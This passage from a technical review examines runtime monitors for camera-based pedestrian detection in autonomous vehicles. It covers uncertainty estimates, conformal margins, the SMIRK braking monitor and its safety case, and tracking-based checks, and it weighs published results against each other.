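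Even that holds only while conditions stay similar. If 75% of the boxes scored 0.9 were right on the developer's daytime images but only half are right at night, the table still returns 0.75. Conde and colleagues tested histogram binning with the small YOLOv5 on PASCAL VOC, a collection of everyday photographs. It reduced the D-ECE on ordinary test images, but improved none of the four calibration measures they used on images with strong artificial noise and blur.

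A more serious weakness of D-ECE is that it counts only reported boxes. A detector could report 100 pedestrians at 0.9 confidence, be right about 90 of them, miss 200 others and still have a perfect D-ECE of 0. As Conde and colleagues made the images worse, the D-ECE rose slightly and then fell. One likely reason is that a detector reports fewer boxes on bad images, and the objects it misses don't affect the D-ECE.

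Their alternative, the quadratic global calibration score, adds (1 − s)² for every correct box, s² for every false one and 1 for every missed object. In the example frame with the poster, the five boxes contribute 1.06 and the three objects without a correct box contribute 3. Recalibration can reduce only the boxes' contribution. On PASCAL VOC, the score nearly doubled as the noise and blur increased.

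No correction can reveal a missed pedestrian, because she has no reported box and so no score.

### Candidates below the threshold

A pedestrian that YOLOv5 doesn't report may still have a candidate box below the confidence threshold. A pedestrian in the rain, for example, might score only 0.24 because her objectness is 0.6 and the class probability is split between pedestrian and cyclist. A monitor can look for such candidates by applying a second, lower threshold to the same output, running non-maximum suppression (NMS) again and checking for boxes that don't overlap any reported one. This doesn't require another pass through the network.

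Sahu, Sural and colleagues (2025), in *ObjectTransforms for Uncertainty Quantification and Reduction in Vision-Based Perception for Autonomous Vehicles*, show a crossing at night where YOLOv8x missed a pedestrian and a car at a threshold of 0.1. Both appeared at 0.05, along with several false detections. The team also counted correct and false detections on 1,484 test images from the driving dataset nuImages:

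| Threshold | Correct detections | False detections |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3,349 | 938 |
| 0.01 | 4,818 | 1,864 |

The lower threshold added 1,469 correct detections and 926 false ones, so about 61% of the additional boxes were right. That is surprisingly high, because if the scores were calibrated, at most a quarter of the boxes scoring between 0.01 and 0.25 would be right. Either this detector was badly underconfident or the count left out many weak candidates, so the ratio may not hold for YOLOv5.

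A car can't brake for every low-confidence candidate box. The monitor could consider only boxes in the car's path, or respond by slowing the car slightly. It could also require several neighbouring grid cells to propose nearly the same box, but those cells draw on much of the same image area and can easily make the same mistake. Lowering the confidence threshold won't help if a pedestrian's candidate boxes score no higher than those of the hedge behind her.

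### Repeated runs with dropout

A second way to get more out of the detector is to run it several times with small changes and see whether its answer stays the same. Dropout is one source of such changes. It sets a random selection of activations to zero, normally only during training, to keep the network from relying too heavily on any one of them. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it switched on while the detector is in use:

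1. Run the detector on the same frame several times, each time with a different random selection.
2. Group boxes from different runs that overlap strongly, since they probably belong to the same object.
3. For each group, calculate the mean and the spread of the scores, the box coordinates and the class probabilities.

Five runs on one frame might give these results:

| Object | Scores | Other changes | What is uncertain |
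|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian at the kerb | 0.88, 0.86, 0.89, 0.87, 0.90 | None | Very little |
| Figure on a poster | 0.61, 0.20, 0.55, no box, 0.44 | None | Whether there is an object |
| Person pushing a bicycle | 0.70, 0.66, 0.72, 0.68, 0.71 | Class alternates between pedestrian and cyclist | What it is |
| Car behind a van | 0.81, 0.79, 0.83, 0.80, 0.82 | Left edge moves by 40 pixels | Where it ends |

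The standard deviation of the scores is 0.014 for the pedestrian and 0.23 for the poster, if the run without a box counts as a score of 0. If the software skips that run, the poster's standard deviation falls to 0.16. This would make the detection look more reliable, even though the missing box is the strongest sign that it is unreliable.

This kind of spread mainly reflects epistemic uncertainty, which comes from gaps in what the network has learned. More training data can reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the image itself. If a van hides one end of a car, for example, more training will not enable the network to locate that end exactly.

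Ten sequential runs of YOLOv5s take about 64 milliseconds on a V100, roughly twice the time between frames at 30 frames a second. If dropout affects only the last layers, the backbone runs only once, which saves much of that time. YOLOv5's standard detection models have no dropout layers, so the developer must add them and retrain.

Sahu and colleagues ran YOLOv8x ten times with dropout to compare two ways of training it. Training on images in which they had recoloured individual objects reduced the spread across runs by up to 20%. They didn't report whether the spread was larger for false detections than for correct ones, as a monitor would need it to be.

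### Ensembles that agree on the wrong answer

An ensemble replaces the random changes with several separately trained networks. They all process the same frame, and the monitor again groups the boxes and measures the spread. Five YOLOv5s networks would need five passes, or 32 milliseconds, and five times the memory for weights. They would also have to differ enough, for instance by starting from different random weights, that they don't always make the same errors.

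In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) at the US standards institute NIST used five detectors of different designs: YOLOv8, YOLOv9, two versions of DETR and the faster RT-DETR. They simulated a car approaching a stop sign at 48 km/h in CARLA. At each distance, they calculated the mean and standard deviation of the five stop-sign scores, counting scores below 0.20 as zero. They required the mean to reach 0.75 before the car was 25.55 metres from the sign, the distance it needed to stop on a dry road.

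The first set of tests covered 972 scenarios, combining three levels each of cloud, rain, fog, sun height and sun direction with four degrees of occlusion. A second set added 1,056 harder scenarios. The detector had no difficulty in many scenarios, where its confidence scores had a high mean and little spread well before the stopping distance. Among the weather and light conditions, fog and a low sun had the greatest effect.

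In one clear-weather scenario, a parked ambulance hid part of the sign. The mean confidence was almost zero at 25.55 metres and passed 0.75 only within 13.55 metres. The spread was large between about 25 and 10 metres, so it would have given a warning, but only once the car could no longer stop comfortably.

In another scenario, the car approached an altered stop sign in bright daylight. The five detectors' mean confidence score fell from about 0.65 to 0.15 as the car came closer, and the spread shrank because all five now gave the sign a low score.

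The same thing happened on a real road. A person stood partly in front of the sign while the test car drove at 40 km/h. At the stopping distance of 19 metres, the mean was about 0.00, with almost no spread. It reached 0.75 just before 13 metres. On a slower drive at 16 km/h, the mean dropped suddenly from 0.85 to 0.15 at about 10 metres, but this time the spread increased sharply.

Vassilev and colleagues conclude that a low mean score with a small spread indicates a failure of the whole system. This inference works in a test, where the researchers know that there is a stop sign. On an ordinary drive, five scores of zero are also the correct result wherever there is no stop sign, and the monitor can't distinguish the two cases.

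A single detector that misses a sign can make the mean fail the test, even if the other four score it highly. For example, four scores of 0.9 and one of 0 give a mean of 0.72. The 0.20 cut-off also discards low-scoring candidates that might have shown that something was there.

The study covered only stop signs, and its real-world part consisted of two drives. Copies of YOLOv5 trained on the same images would probably share more errors than these five designs do, which would make false agreement more common.

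### Repeated runs on altered images

The developer can also change the image instead of the network, which works even with a sealed detector from a supplier. YOLOv5's standard procedure for this is test-time augmentation, which processes the image at 100%, 83% and 67% of its size, also uses mirroring, and merges all candidates before NMS. The three passes process about 2.1 times as many pixels as one normal pass.

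Test-time augmentation runs the detector on the original image and on altered copies, such as a mirrored one, and then merges the results. Conde and colleagues found that it slightly improved the three of their measures that count missed objects, with larger improvements on noisy and blurred images. Unlike histogram binning, it can find objects that the detector missed in the original image. A monitor would have to compare the results before the merge to check, for example, whether a pedestrian appears only in the mirrored image.

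ObjectTransforms changes individual objects instead of the whole frame. After a normal run, the software alters the hue, saturation and brightness of each detected object and runs the detector again. A real car should remain a car in a slightly different colour, so Sahu and colleagues treat large changes in the score or the box as a sign of error. They combine the two variances:

U = 0.25 · (variance of the box) + 0.75 · (variance of the score)

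The variance of the score was on average 4.2 times as large for false detections as for correct ones, and the variance of the box height was 11 times as large. The team then removed every detection for which U exceeded a limit:

| Threshold | Limit for U | Correct detections kept | False detections kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | None | 3,349 | 938 |
| 0.25 | 0.146 | 3,186 | 640 |
| 0.01 | 0.146 | 3,719 | 685 |
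| 0.01 | 0.19 | 4,156 | 908 |

The last row has 24% more correct detections than the first and slightly fewer false ones. Lowering the confidence threshold alone could never achieve this, because it cannot remove false detections. The recoloured runs therefore contain information that the confidence score lacks.

In the second row, the filter removed 298 false detections but also 163 correct ones, each of which became a missed object. A monitor that marks unstable boxes as doubtful would be safer than one that removes them.

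These figures are probably too favourable, because Sahu and colleagues chose the weights by searching on the test images. The limits also don't fit the published variances. With an average score variance of 0.026 for false detections, at most 13% of them could exceed 0.146, yet the filter removed 32%. The software may have rescaled the values first. Either way, anyone using the method has to set new limits, especially for YOLOv5, whose score includes an objectness value that YOLOv8 does not have.

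The method ran at 5 frames per second with YOLOv8x on an Nvidia L4, a data-centre graphics processor. At 50 km/h, a car travels 2.8 metres between frames. Sahu and colleagues expect smaller models to be faster but did not test them. The method also needs a box before it can recolour anything, so it can help with a missed pedestrian only if a lower threshold first produces a candidate box for that pedestrian.

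### Margins with a guarantee

Conformal prediction answers a narrower question: how much larger must a box be to contain the whole object with a chosen probability? *Object Detection With Probabilistic Guarantees* (2022) applied it to pedestrian detection, and Zouzou and colleagues used the same approach with YOLOv5s. The developer needs labelled images that were not part of the training:

1. Run the detector on these calibration images and match its boxes with the hand-drawn ones.
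2. For each side of each matched box, measure how many pixels the real object extends beyond it. The value is negative if the box is too large.
3. Choose the error rate α, for example 10% for the whole box, and allow a quarter of it, 2.5%, for each side.
4. Sort the n errors for each side and take the one at position (1 − α/4) · (n + 1), rounded up.
5. On the road, move each side of every new box outwards by that amount.

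With 999 matched boxes, the margin for each side is the 975th smallest error on that side, since 0.975 × 1,000 = 975. If that error is 12 pixels on the left, every new box is extended 12 pixels to the left. Each margin is then too small at most 2.5% of the time, so at least one of the four is too small at most 10% of the time. Dividing α among the four sides in this way is called the Bonferroni correction. The 10% limit holds however the four errors are related, but the margins are often larger than necessary.

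Tight boxes rarely contain the whole object without such margins. If each side were equally likely to fall inside or outside the object's true edge, independently of the others, the box would enclose the whole object only one time in 16. In *Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Detection of Railway Signals* (2023), 10.6% of the boxes around detected signals enclosed the entire signal before the correction and 92.1% did afterwards, against a target of 90%.

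Zouzou and colleagues tested YOLOv5s on images of runways seen from landing aircraft. They added margins to the predicted boxes, aiming to enclose 70% of the runways. Boxes with fixed margins of 11.8 pixels on the left, 8.9 on the right, 5.8 at the top and 8.5 at the bottom enclosed 77.1%, and boxes with margins proportional to their size enclosed 75.9%.

Runways are large, and each image contained only one. On a street, the same fixed margins would give a pedestrian 7 pixels wide a box almost 28 pixels wide, which might cover half the pavement. Proportional margins avoid this, but neither kind can serve as an alarm, because the same rule applies to every box, whether or not the object was hard to detect.

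Scaled conformal prediction makes the margin depend on the individual detection. Ries, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction*, trained EfficientDet-d0, a small one-stage detector, to output an expected error σ for each box coordinate. Training minimises a loss of this form:

L = (y − ŷ)² / (2σ²) + ln σ

For an error of 10 pixels, a predicted standard deviation of σ = 2 gives a loss of 13.2, σ = 10 gives 2.8 and σ = 50 gives 3.9. The loss is lowest when σ matches the size of the network's errors, and in earlier work σ was related to occlusion, distance and image quality. The margin around the box is q · σ, where q comes from the calibration images. Computing the margin takes a single pass through the network, and a monitor could reject a box whose margin is too wide for the planner to use. A developer would have to extend YOLOv5's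 output layer and retrain the network.

Ries and colleagues allowed an error of 10% per side, which guarantees only 60% for the whole box. The table gives the share of objects fully enclosed and the mean IoU between the enlarged box and the real one:

| Dataset | Enclosed, same margin for all | Enclosed, scaled | IoU, same margin for all | IoU, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 75% | 72% | 0.75 | 0.80 |
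| BDD | 74% | 72% | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| CODA | 72% | 70% | 0.45 | 0.51 |

Scaling made the boxes tighter and only slightly reduced coverage, which stayed well above 60%. Still, a box that encloses an object with an IoU of 0.46 is more than twice as large as the object. Stricter guarantees require larger boxes. With 5% per side and a slightly different procedure on KITTI, the boxes fully enclosed 88% of the objects, but the IoU fell to 0.70 with scaling and 0.59 without it.

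### Why driving strains the guarantee

The guarantee requires the calibration data and the new data to be exchangeable, which means that if the old and new boxes were shuffled together, no statistical test should be able to tell which were new. Calibrating in summer and then driving in winter violates this condition, and the margins may then be too small without any sign of it.

Ries and colleagues used a detector trained on BDD for their CODA experiment, but they calculated the margins from CODA data. In every experiment, they split the data at random into 80% for calibration and 20% for testing. The good coverage on CODA therefore doesn't show what would have happened with margins from BDD.

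The condition is hard to meet even within a single drive, because consecutive video frames are similar. If YOLOv5's bounding box leaves out a pedestrian's legs in one frame, it will probably do so in the next 20 as well. The boxes could therefore reach 90% coverage over a year of driving and still fail in every frame of one encounter.

The guarantee is also an average over all objects. If 80% of them are cars and 20% are pedestrians, coverage of 97.5% for cars and 60% for pedestrians averages to the guaranteed 90%. Separate margins for each class solve this in principle, but the true class is unknown at runtime. In *Adaptive Bounding Box Uncertainties via Two-Step Conformal Prediction*, Timans, Straehle and colleagues first compute a set of plausible classes and then use the margins for that set, which extends the guarantee to misclassified objects. Ries and colleagues tried this on KITTI,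 where the set contained 1.8 classes on average. With scaled margins, coverage rose from 72% to 76% and IoU fell from 0.80 to 0.77.

All these percentages refer only to detected objects. *(Smaller) bounding box prediction regions* (Cyusa Mukama, 2024) states this limit for its own method on BDD100K. If the YOLOv8 model that found 64.3% of the people in COCO photographs had margins that enclosed 90% of those it found, it would enclose about 58 of every 100 people. About 36 would still have no box because the model did not detect them.

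## Checking each detected pedestrian before the car brakes

An automatic emergency braking system that uses YOLOv5 has a fraction of a second to determine whether a detection justifies braking hard. SMIRK, an open-source research system, has a runtime monitor between the detector and the brakes. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes the system and its safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. SMIRK runs only in the driving simulator ESI Pro-SiVIC, but it does use YOLOv5, and the team measured the detector's errors with and without the monitor.

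### One pedestrian on an empty road

The operational design domain (ODD) is deliberately small. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane country road between green fields, in clear daylight and with clean sensors. There is no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h.

The team generated all images in the simulator, using eight human figures and five plain geometric shapes. The shapes stand in for objects that should not make the car brake. Each figure appears in 616 scenarios with different speeds, directions and distances, and each shape in 20. No figure or shape appears in more than one of the three data sets:

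| Data set | Pedestrians | Shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Man in casual clothes, woman in business casual, man in business clothes | Cylinder |
| Internal test | Woman in casual clothes, man in business casual | Sphere, cone |
| Verification | Woman in business clothes, child, male construction worker | Cube, pyramid |

Borg and colleagues trained YOLOv5s from scratch on the development images, with "pedestrian" as its only class. They set the confidence threshold at 0.448, which gave one false detection per 1,000 validation images. Engineers who had not helped develop the model ran the final verification.

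### From the radar to the brakes

Suppose that the car is travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) and a pedestrian is standing on the road 55 metres ahead. The scores and errors in this example are invented, but the steps and limits are SMIRK's:

1. The radar detects an object. SMIRK divides the distance by the closing speed to get the time to collision, 55/15, or 3.7 seconds. This is below the limit of 4 seconds, so the check begins.
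2. YOLOv5 processes the latest camera image and reports a pedestrian with a score of 0.81. If it had reported nobody, the check would end here and the car would not brake.
3. An autoencoder rebuilds the detected object with an error of 0.002. The limit is 0.004, so the detection passes.
4. A rule engine checks whether the detection is physically plausible.
5. The uncertainty manager, which coordinates steps 3 and 4, combines the results and lets the brake signal pass. SMIRK then brakes with full force.

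As an example of a rule, Borg and colleagues mention that pedestrians do not fly. The camera's geometry shows how software could check this. The image is 752 pixels wide and covers an angle of 45°, which corresponds to a focal length of about 900 pixels. An object's real height is then roughly

height = box height in pixels × distance / 900

A box 29 pixels high at 55 metres fits a person 1.77 metres tall. A box 100 pixels high at the same distance would mean a person over 6 metres tall, so a rule could reject it. A rule could also check the box's position. If the camera is 1.3 metres above a flat road, the feet of someone 55 metres away should appear about 21 pixels below the horizon, and a box whose bottom edge is above the horizon belongs to something in the air.

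Such rules are quick to compute and easy to inspect, but they assume a flat road and a fully visible body. If the road climbs ahead, a real pedestrian's feet can appear above the horizon, and if a guardrail hides someone's legs, the box is too short. The rules also accept a life-size statue standing on the ground. Borg and colleagues don't report how many detections the rule engine rejected, so its contribution is unknown.

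### What goes into the autoencoder

At first, the team gave the autoencoder the whole camera image. This looked promising for detecting large changes such as nightfall or heavy fog, but it could not distinguish the shapes from pedestrians because most of the error came from the background.

The team therefore tried three ways of cutting out the detected object. One used a square around the centre of the bounding box, and another padded the box with grey to make it square. The third, which gave the best results, stretched the contents of the box to the average proportions of a pedestrian in the development data.

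The encoder compresses this crop by 96.66%, to 1,024 numbers. The crop must therefore contain about 30,700 numbers, or about 10,200 pixels with three colour values each.

Borg and colleagues set the reconstruction error limit at 0.004 so that the number of rejected validation samples roughly matched the number of outliers among them. Matching the counts doesn't ensure that the rejected samples are the outliers. With 60 cylinders in the data, a limit that rejects 50 cylinders and 10 pedestrians would also match the count. On a real road, nobody knows the share of outliers in advance.

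The autoencoder could not reliably tell cylinders from pedestrians at close range, so SMIRK uses it only for objects at least 10 metres away. Borg and colleagues attribute the failure to the small number of close-up training images. Stretching the contents of each detection box may also contribute. The box around the pedestrian 55 metres away covers only about 29 × 11 pixels, so stretching it to more than 10,000 pixels produces a smooth picture that is easy to rebuild. A close-up is harder to rebuild because it contains folds, hands and a face.

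Once SMIRK's monitor rejects an object, that object stays rejected in all later frames. This helps with a cone that the monitor correctly rejects at 40 metres but could no longer assess at 8. However, it also makes wrong rejections permanent, so the car doesn't brake for a pedestrian who has been rejected in even one frame. Without this policy, SMIRK could accept the pedestrian in the next frame, a tenth of a second later, by which time the car would have travelled 1.5 metres.

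### Fewer false detections, more missed pedestrians

The verification data contain 158,066 images with distances of up to 80 metres. On these images, the autoencoder had the following effect:

| Result | YOLOv5 alone | With the autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Correct detections | 151,976 | 149,214 |
| False detections | 330 | 23 |
| Missed pedestrians | 210 | 2,972 |

The autoencoder removed 307 false detections and 2,762 correct ones, or about nine correct detections for every false one. It did much better on the internal test data, where it removed 431 false detections and caused only 20 additional misses.

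YOLOv5 often mistook the shapes for pedestrians. Subtracting the pedestrian images from the published verification total leaves 708 images of cubes and pyramids within 80 metres, and YOLOv5 reported a pedestrian in 306 of them (43%). The same calculation for the spheres and cones in the internal test gives 428 of 708 (60%). The autoencoder rejected all of these detections, although cylinders were the only shapes in the development data.

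The remaining 23 false detections were boxes on real pedestrians with an IoU below 0.5, so braking would have been correct. Borg and colleagues therefore distinguish false detections, which they count on single images, from "ghost braking", in which the car brakes although nobody is in its way.

The construction worker accounts for 2,546 of the 2,762 new misses, the child for 203 and the businesswoman for 13. All of them occurred within 50 metres, where the autoencoder rejected roughly one in eleven images of the worker. YOLOv5 alone had missed him in only 54 images across all distances, fewer than for the child or the businesswoman. The autoencoder probably rejected him because of his clothing, since the development data contained only casual and business clothes. He was unusual compared with the training data but well within the detector's model scope, so these rejections were false alarms.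 On a real road, such false alarms would affect construction workers, who often work next to moving traffic.

The monitor also reduced recall from 84% to 78% for pedestrians at the edge of the image, who were only partly visible as they entered or left the camera's view.

### Six requirements and one discrepancy

Borg and colleagues set numerical limits for the component that recognises pedestrians. This table gives four of them with the verification results:

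| Requirement | Limit in the test | YOLOv5 alone | With the autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections per image, up to 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians per image, up to 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image, up to 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Sequences of five images with two or more misses, up to 80 m | At most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

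The other two requirements concern position and speed. The largest position error was 12.8 centimetres, below the limit of 50. In the system tests, the component took at most 51.6 milliseconds per image, about half of the 100 milliseconds allowed.

YOLOv5 alone exceeds the limit on false detections, which is the main argument for the monitor. With the autoencoder, SMIRK meets every limit in the table, and the verification team concluded that it satisfied all requirements. But the written requirement allows only 1% of sequences to have more than one miss, while the test allows 3%. SMIRK with the autoencoder exceeds the written limit, at 2.3%, because the monitor causes too many repeated misses. Neither version therefore meets all the written limits.

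The result for false detections also depends on the mix of test images. Only 0.4% of the images within 80 metres showed a shape. If one in ten had shown a cube or a pyramid, YOLOv5 alone would have made false detections in about 4% of all images, 40 times the limit.

The team then tested the complete system in 25 simulated encounters with pedestrians. SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all of them and prevented 23 collisions. In one of the other two, a pedestrian 20 metres away ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second, and the car had hardly slowed when it hit her. In the other, the pedestrian started 15 metres away, and braking reduced the car's speed from 11 to 3.1 metres per second. In 13 further scenarios with shapes instead of pedestrians, SMIRK never braked. It also passed when the team repeated all 38 scenarios with random changes of up to 10% in the parameters.

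The construction worker appeared in four of the encounters, and SMIRK braked for him each time. Four encounters are too few to rule out a problem that affects one image in eleven.

### Why the monitor cannot recover a missed pedestrian

SMIRK brakes only if the radar, YOLOv5 and the monitor all give a positive result. This leaves six possible cases once the radar has found an object on a collision course:

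| Object | YOLOv5 reports a pedestrian? | Monitor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | Yes | Accepts | The car brakes correctly |
| Pedestrian | Yes | Rejects | New miss |
| Pedestrian | No | Does not run | The miss remains |
| Cone | Yes | Rejects | The monitor prevents ghost braking |
| Cone | Yes | Accepts | Ghost braking |
| Cone | No | Does not run | The car correctly drives on |

The monitor can only prevent braking, not trigger it. Like the feature monitors that check single detections, it has nothing to examine when YOLOv5 misses the pedestrian. SMIRK then does not brake, even though the radar has detected an object in the car's path.

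Recall can therefore only fall or stay the same:

recall with monitor = recall of YOLOv5 × (1 − share of correct detections rejected)

In the verification data, YOLOv5 found 99.9% of the pedestrians within 80 metres, and the autoencoder rejected 1.8% of these detections, which left a recall of 98.0%. A better autoencoder would reject fewer real people, but it could not raise recall above 99.9%.

Borg, Bronson and colleagues (2021) made a broader claim for the monitor when SMIRK was still being planned, with YOLOv3 as its detector. In *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI*, they wrote that the monitor would mitigate the hazards of missed pedestrians, though elsewhere in the paper they described its purpose as reducing false detections.

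The promise makes some sense for a monitor that examines the whole image. Under the 2021 plan, SMIRK would stop relying on the detector when an image looked highly unusual and prompt the driver to take over. This could help in thick fog even if the detector detected no pedestrians, as long as the monitor ran on every image and the driver reacted in time. The 2022 version, however, runs only after YOLOv5 has reported a pedestrian, and its autoencoder examines only the part of the image inside the bounding box.

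Both papers treat ghost braking as the hazard that most needs a technical safeguard. A driver can still brake for a pedestrian whom SMIRK misses, but has almost no chance to counteract sudden full braking. This reasoning suits a driver-assistance system. In a vehicle without an attentive driver, nobody would brake for the missed pedestrian, so rejecting nine correct detections for each false one would be much harder to justify.

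### What the safety case covers

The safety case follows AMLAS, a method from the University of York for arguing that a machine-learning component is safe. AMLAS prescribes 34 pieces of evidence, from the description of the ODD to the test results. The main claim is that SMIRK's component for recognising pedestrians meets its safety requirements within the ODD. Under this claim, one argument deals with missed pedestrians and another with ghost braking, and the monitor is the evidence for the argument about ghost braking. Borg and colleagues conclude that the evidence is sufficient to show that the machine learning in SMIRK is safe, given its ODD.

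The requirement on ghost braking covers only false detections that do not resemble the training data. A statue or life-size poster of a pedestrian does resemble that data, so SMIRK could brake for one without violating the requirement. The tests did not include statues or posters. They also did not include animals or real traffic cones, which Borg and colleagues mention as possible causes of ghost braking.

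They acknowledge that the simulator limits the value of such negative examples. Apart from moving clouds, nothing appears in a scene unless someone adds it, whereas a real roadside has bins, signposts and bushes that YOLOv5 could mistake for people. The radar simulation is also simple, with one radar signature for all pedestrians and another for all shapes.

RISE, the Swedish research institute responsible for SMIRK, says on the project's GitHub page that the safety case covers only the new problems that machine learning introduces. RISE assumes that the rest of the development meets the established safety standard for road vehicles, and it gives no assurance for external software. It also says that nobody should use SMIRK in a real vehicle under any circumstances.

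In *PCICF*, Gu, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues (2025) say the original SMIRK images do not represent city junctions well enough because they never show more than one pedestrian. Their MoreSMIRK data set adds 104 sequences with up to three pedestrians crossing from each side. They used it to classify crossings in real videos, not to test SMIRK's monitor. According to AI Sweden's *SMIRK and MoreSMIRK datasets*, both sets are available to its partners.

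Once SMIRK rejects an object, the object stays rejected, which is unambiguous when the scene contains only one. If a construction worker and a child crossed together, SMIRK would have to track each of them from frame to frame. Otherwise, its rejection of the worker could also stop the car from braking for the child.

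## Comparing detections over time and with other detectors

If YOLOv5 detects a person standing on a crossing in one frame, not in the next, and again in the one after, the middle result is almost certainly wrong, because people do not disappear for a thirtieth of a second. A monitor can detect this error from the boxes alone. It can also compare YOLOv5's boxes with those from another source, such as a second network, a lidar or another car. Either comparison can reveal some missed pedestrians, which SMIRK's monitor cannot do.

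### A pedestrian who vanishes for one frame

To compare boxes over time, software has to work out which boxes belong to the same object. A tracker does this by giving each object an identity, called a track, and predicting where its box should be next. A simple monitor could repeat these steps for every new frame:

1. For each track, predict the new box by moving the last one as far as it moved in the previous frame.
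2. Find the reported box that overlaps the prediction most, whatever its class. If the IoU is at least 0.3, this box continues the track.
3. If no box continues the track, raise the alarm "lost object", unless the prediction is at the edge of the image or behind another object. Use the prediction as the track's position for now, but delete the track after three frames in a row without a box.
4. If the new box has a different class from the previous one, raise the alarm "class change".
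5. Start a new track for every box left over. If the box is in the middle of the image, raise the alarm "sudden appearance".

In this invented example, the tracker is already following a pedestrian who walks to the right. Her box is 40 pixels wide, and its height and vertical position stay the same.

| Frame | Predicted left and right edges | Reported edges | Score | IoU | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
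| 1 | 299–339 | 300–340 | 0.71 | 0.95 | Track continues |
| 2 | 306–346 | 306–346 | 0.66 | 1.00 | Track continues |
| 3 | 312–352 | No box | – | – | Alarm: lost object |
| 4 | 318–358 | 319–359 | 0.58 | 0.95 | Track continues |
| 5 | 326–366 | 325–365 | 0.69 | 0.95 | Track continues |

The monitor raises the alarm in frame 3, but it can only confirm in frame 4 that the pedestrian was still there. Waiting for frame 4 would avoid some false alarms but delay the alarm by 33 milliseconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 0.46 metres. The monitor could also check the predicted position for a candidate below the confidence threshold. A score of 0.22, which is weak evidence at an arbitrary position, is much stronger evidence where the monitor expects a pedestrian.

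*Albireo* (2026), a system for detecting objects in video on small computers, calls a brief miss like this "detector flicker". A tracker can lengthen the gap. If it deletes a track after one missed frame and reports new objects only after three detections, the pedestrian disappears from its output in frames 3, 4 and 5. *Albireo* keeps the track for up to two missed frames in a row if the last real detection had a score of at least 0.5. The pedestrian in the table meets this condition, but one with a steady score of 0.40 would not.

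If a box jumps too far to overlap its predicted position, the algorithm raises two alarms, one for the lost object and one for the sudden appearance. The limit for such a jump can be based on how fast objects can physically move. For a camera with a focal length of 900 pixels, a sideways jump of 50 pixels between frames would mean that a pedestrian 20 metres away had moved 1.1 metres in 33 milliseconds, a speed of 120 km/h. The monitor has to subtract the car's own motion first, since a turn at 30° per second shifts the whole image by about 16 pixels per frame.

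### Class changes and unlikely places

*Monitoring Object Detection Abnormalities via Data-Label and Post-Algorithm Abstractions* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) describes two monitors that use only boxes and classes. One tracks objects regardless of class and then compares the classes, much like step 4 above. In one KITTI sequence, it caught a truck whose label changed to tram in the next frame.

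When two vehicles are close together, the tracker can confuse them and cause a false alarm. To avoid this, the monitor can treat any object within a chosen distance of the predicted position as a possible successor and raise an alarm only if none of them has the old class. Chen and colleagues say this guarantees that the monitor detects class changes if the tracker's error stays below that distance. But if the detector relabels a car as a van when another car is right beside it, the monitor still finds a car within that distance and raises no alarm.

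The other monitor divides the image into 54 regions. For each region and class, it stores the smallest and largest sizes of the labelled objects in the training data, and it rejects detected boxes outside that range. It caught the detector reporting a traffic light as a van, because no labelled van in that region was so small. When the monitor compares two consecutive frames, it also checks whether an object disappeared in a place where labelled objects never do.

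The team first inserted errors into correct labels. The monitors found all 180 class changes, 109 of 112 lost objects, 47 of 50 wrong sizes and 27 of 34 wrong locations, with 23 false alarms in total. They then monitored a fine-tuned Faster R-CNN on five KITTI sequences and checked every alarm by hand:

| Alarm | Correct | False |
|---|---|---|
| Lost object | 486 | 79 |
| Class change | 153 | 14 |
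| Wrong size | 42 | 8 |
| Wrong location | 4 | 0 |

About 87% of the alarms were correct according to these counts, though the paper's introduction gives a success rate of 84%. The test didn't measure how many errors the monitors missed, because the team checked only the alarms. The high detection rates for inserted errors are a poor substitute for a count of missed errors, since a random change to a correct label is probably easier to find than a real error that lasts for several frames.

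The average run time per sequence ranged from 0.039 to 0.072 seconds, but the worst case was 0.155 seconds. A camera recording 30 frames per second delivers more than four new images in that time. Most of the delay came from a tracker that compares image content. Chen and colleagues suggest using a simpler tracker or skipping a check that takes too long.

Both monitors would work with YOLOv5 unchanged, although the counts would differ. The location check is riskier than the others because the training data may contain many pedestrians on pavements and none in the middle of a fast road. The monitor could then reject a pedestrian for whom the car must brake.

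### Rules in temporal logic

Temporal logic states such rules as formulas that a general tool can check. The "lost object" rule might look like this:

G ( seen(p) ∧ inside(p) → F[1,2] seen(p) )

G means "in every frame", and F[1,2] means "in at least one of the next two frames". The expression seen(p) is true if YOLOv5 reports a box for the tracked pedestrian p, and inside(p) is true if that box is away from the edge of the image. So if YOLOv5 detects a pedestrian away from the edge, it must detect them again within two frames.

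In the five-frame example, the condition holds at frame 2 because the pedestrian is detected again in frame 4. It holds trivially at frame 3, where seen(p) is false. The result for frame 5 is not known until frame 6 or 7. A stricter rule with F[1,1] would fail at frame 2. The formula makes explicit how long a gap is permitted and that permitting a longer one delays the alarm.

*PerceMon* (Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2021) presents a tool that checks such formulas while the detector runs. The tool uses Timed Quality Temporal Logic and works with the CARLA simulator and ROS, a common software framework for robots. Ferreira and colleagues mention a monitor by Harper and others that translates rules of the official highway code into logical assertions.

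In her 2023 bachelor's thesis, *Exploring Runtime Monitoring Techniques in the Automotive Domain for Advanced Driver-Assistance Systems*, Radic tried the approach on a small robot that brakes for obstacles, using YOLOv3 and a tracker. She checked four safety requirements and found several violations of each in one test run. Her monitors recorded the violations but did not intervene.

A formula can give the wrong result if the tracker makes a mistake. For example, if the tracker swaps the identities of two pedestrians, the formula can stay true even though YOLOv5 has lost one of them. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022), which adds spatial rules to this kind of logic, assumes that the tracker gives every object a unique identity. Dropping this assumption would require reasoning with probabilities, which the paper does not attempt.

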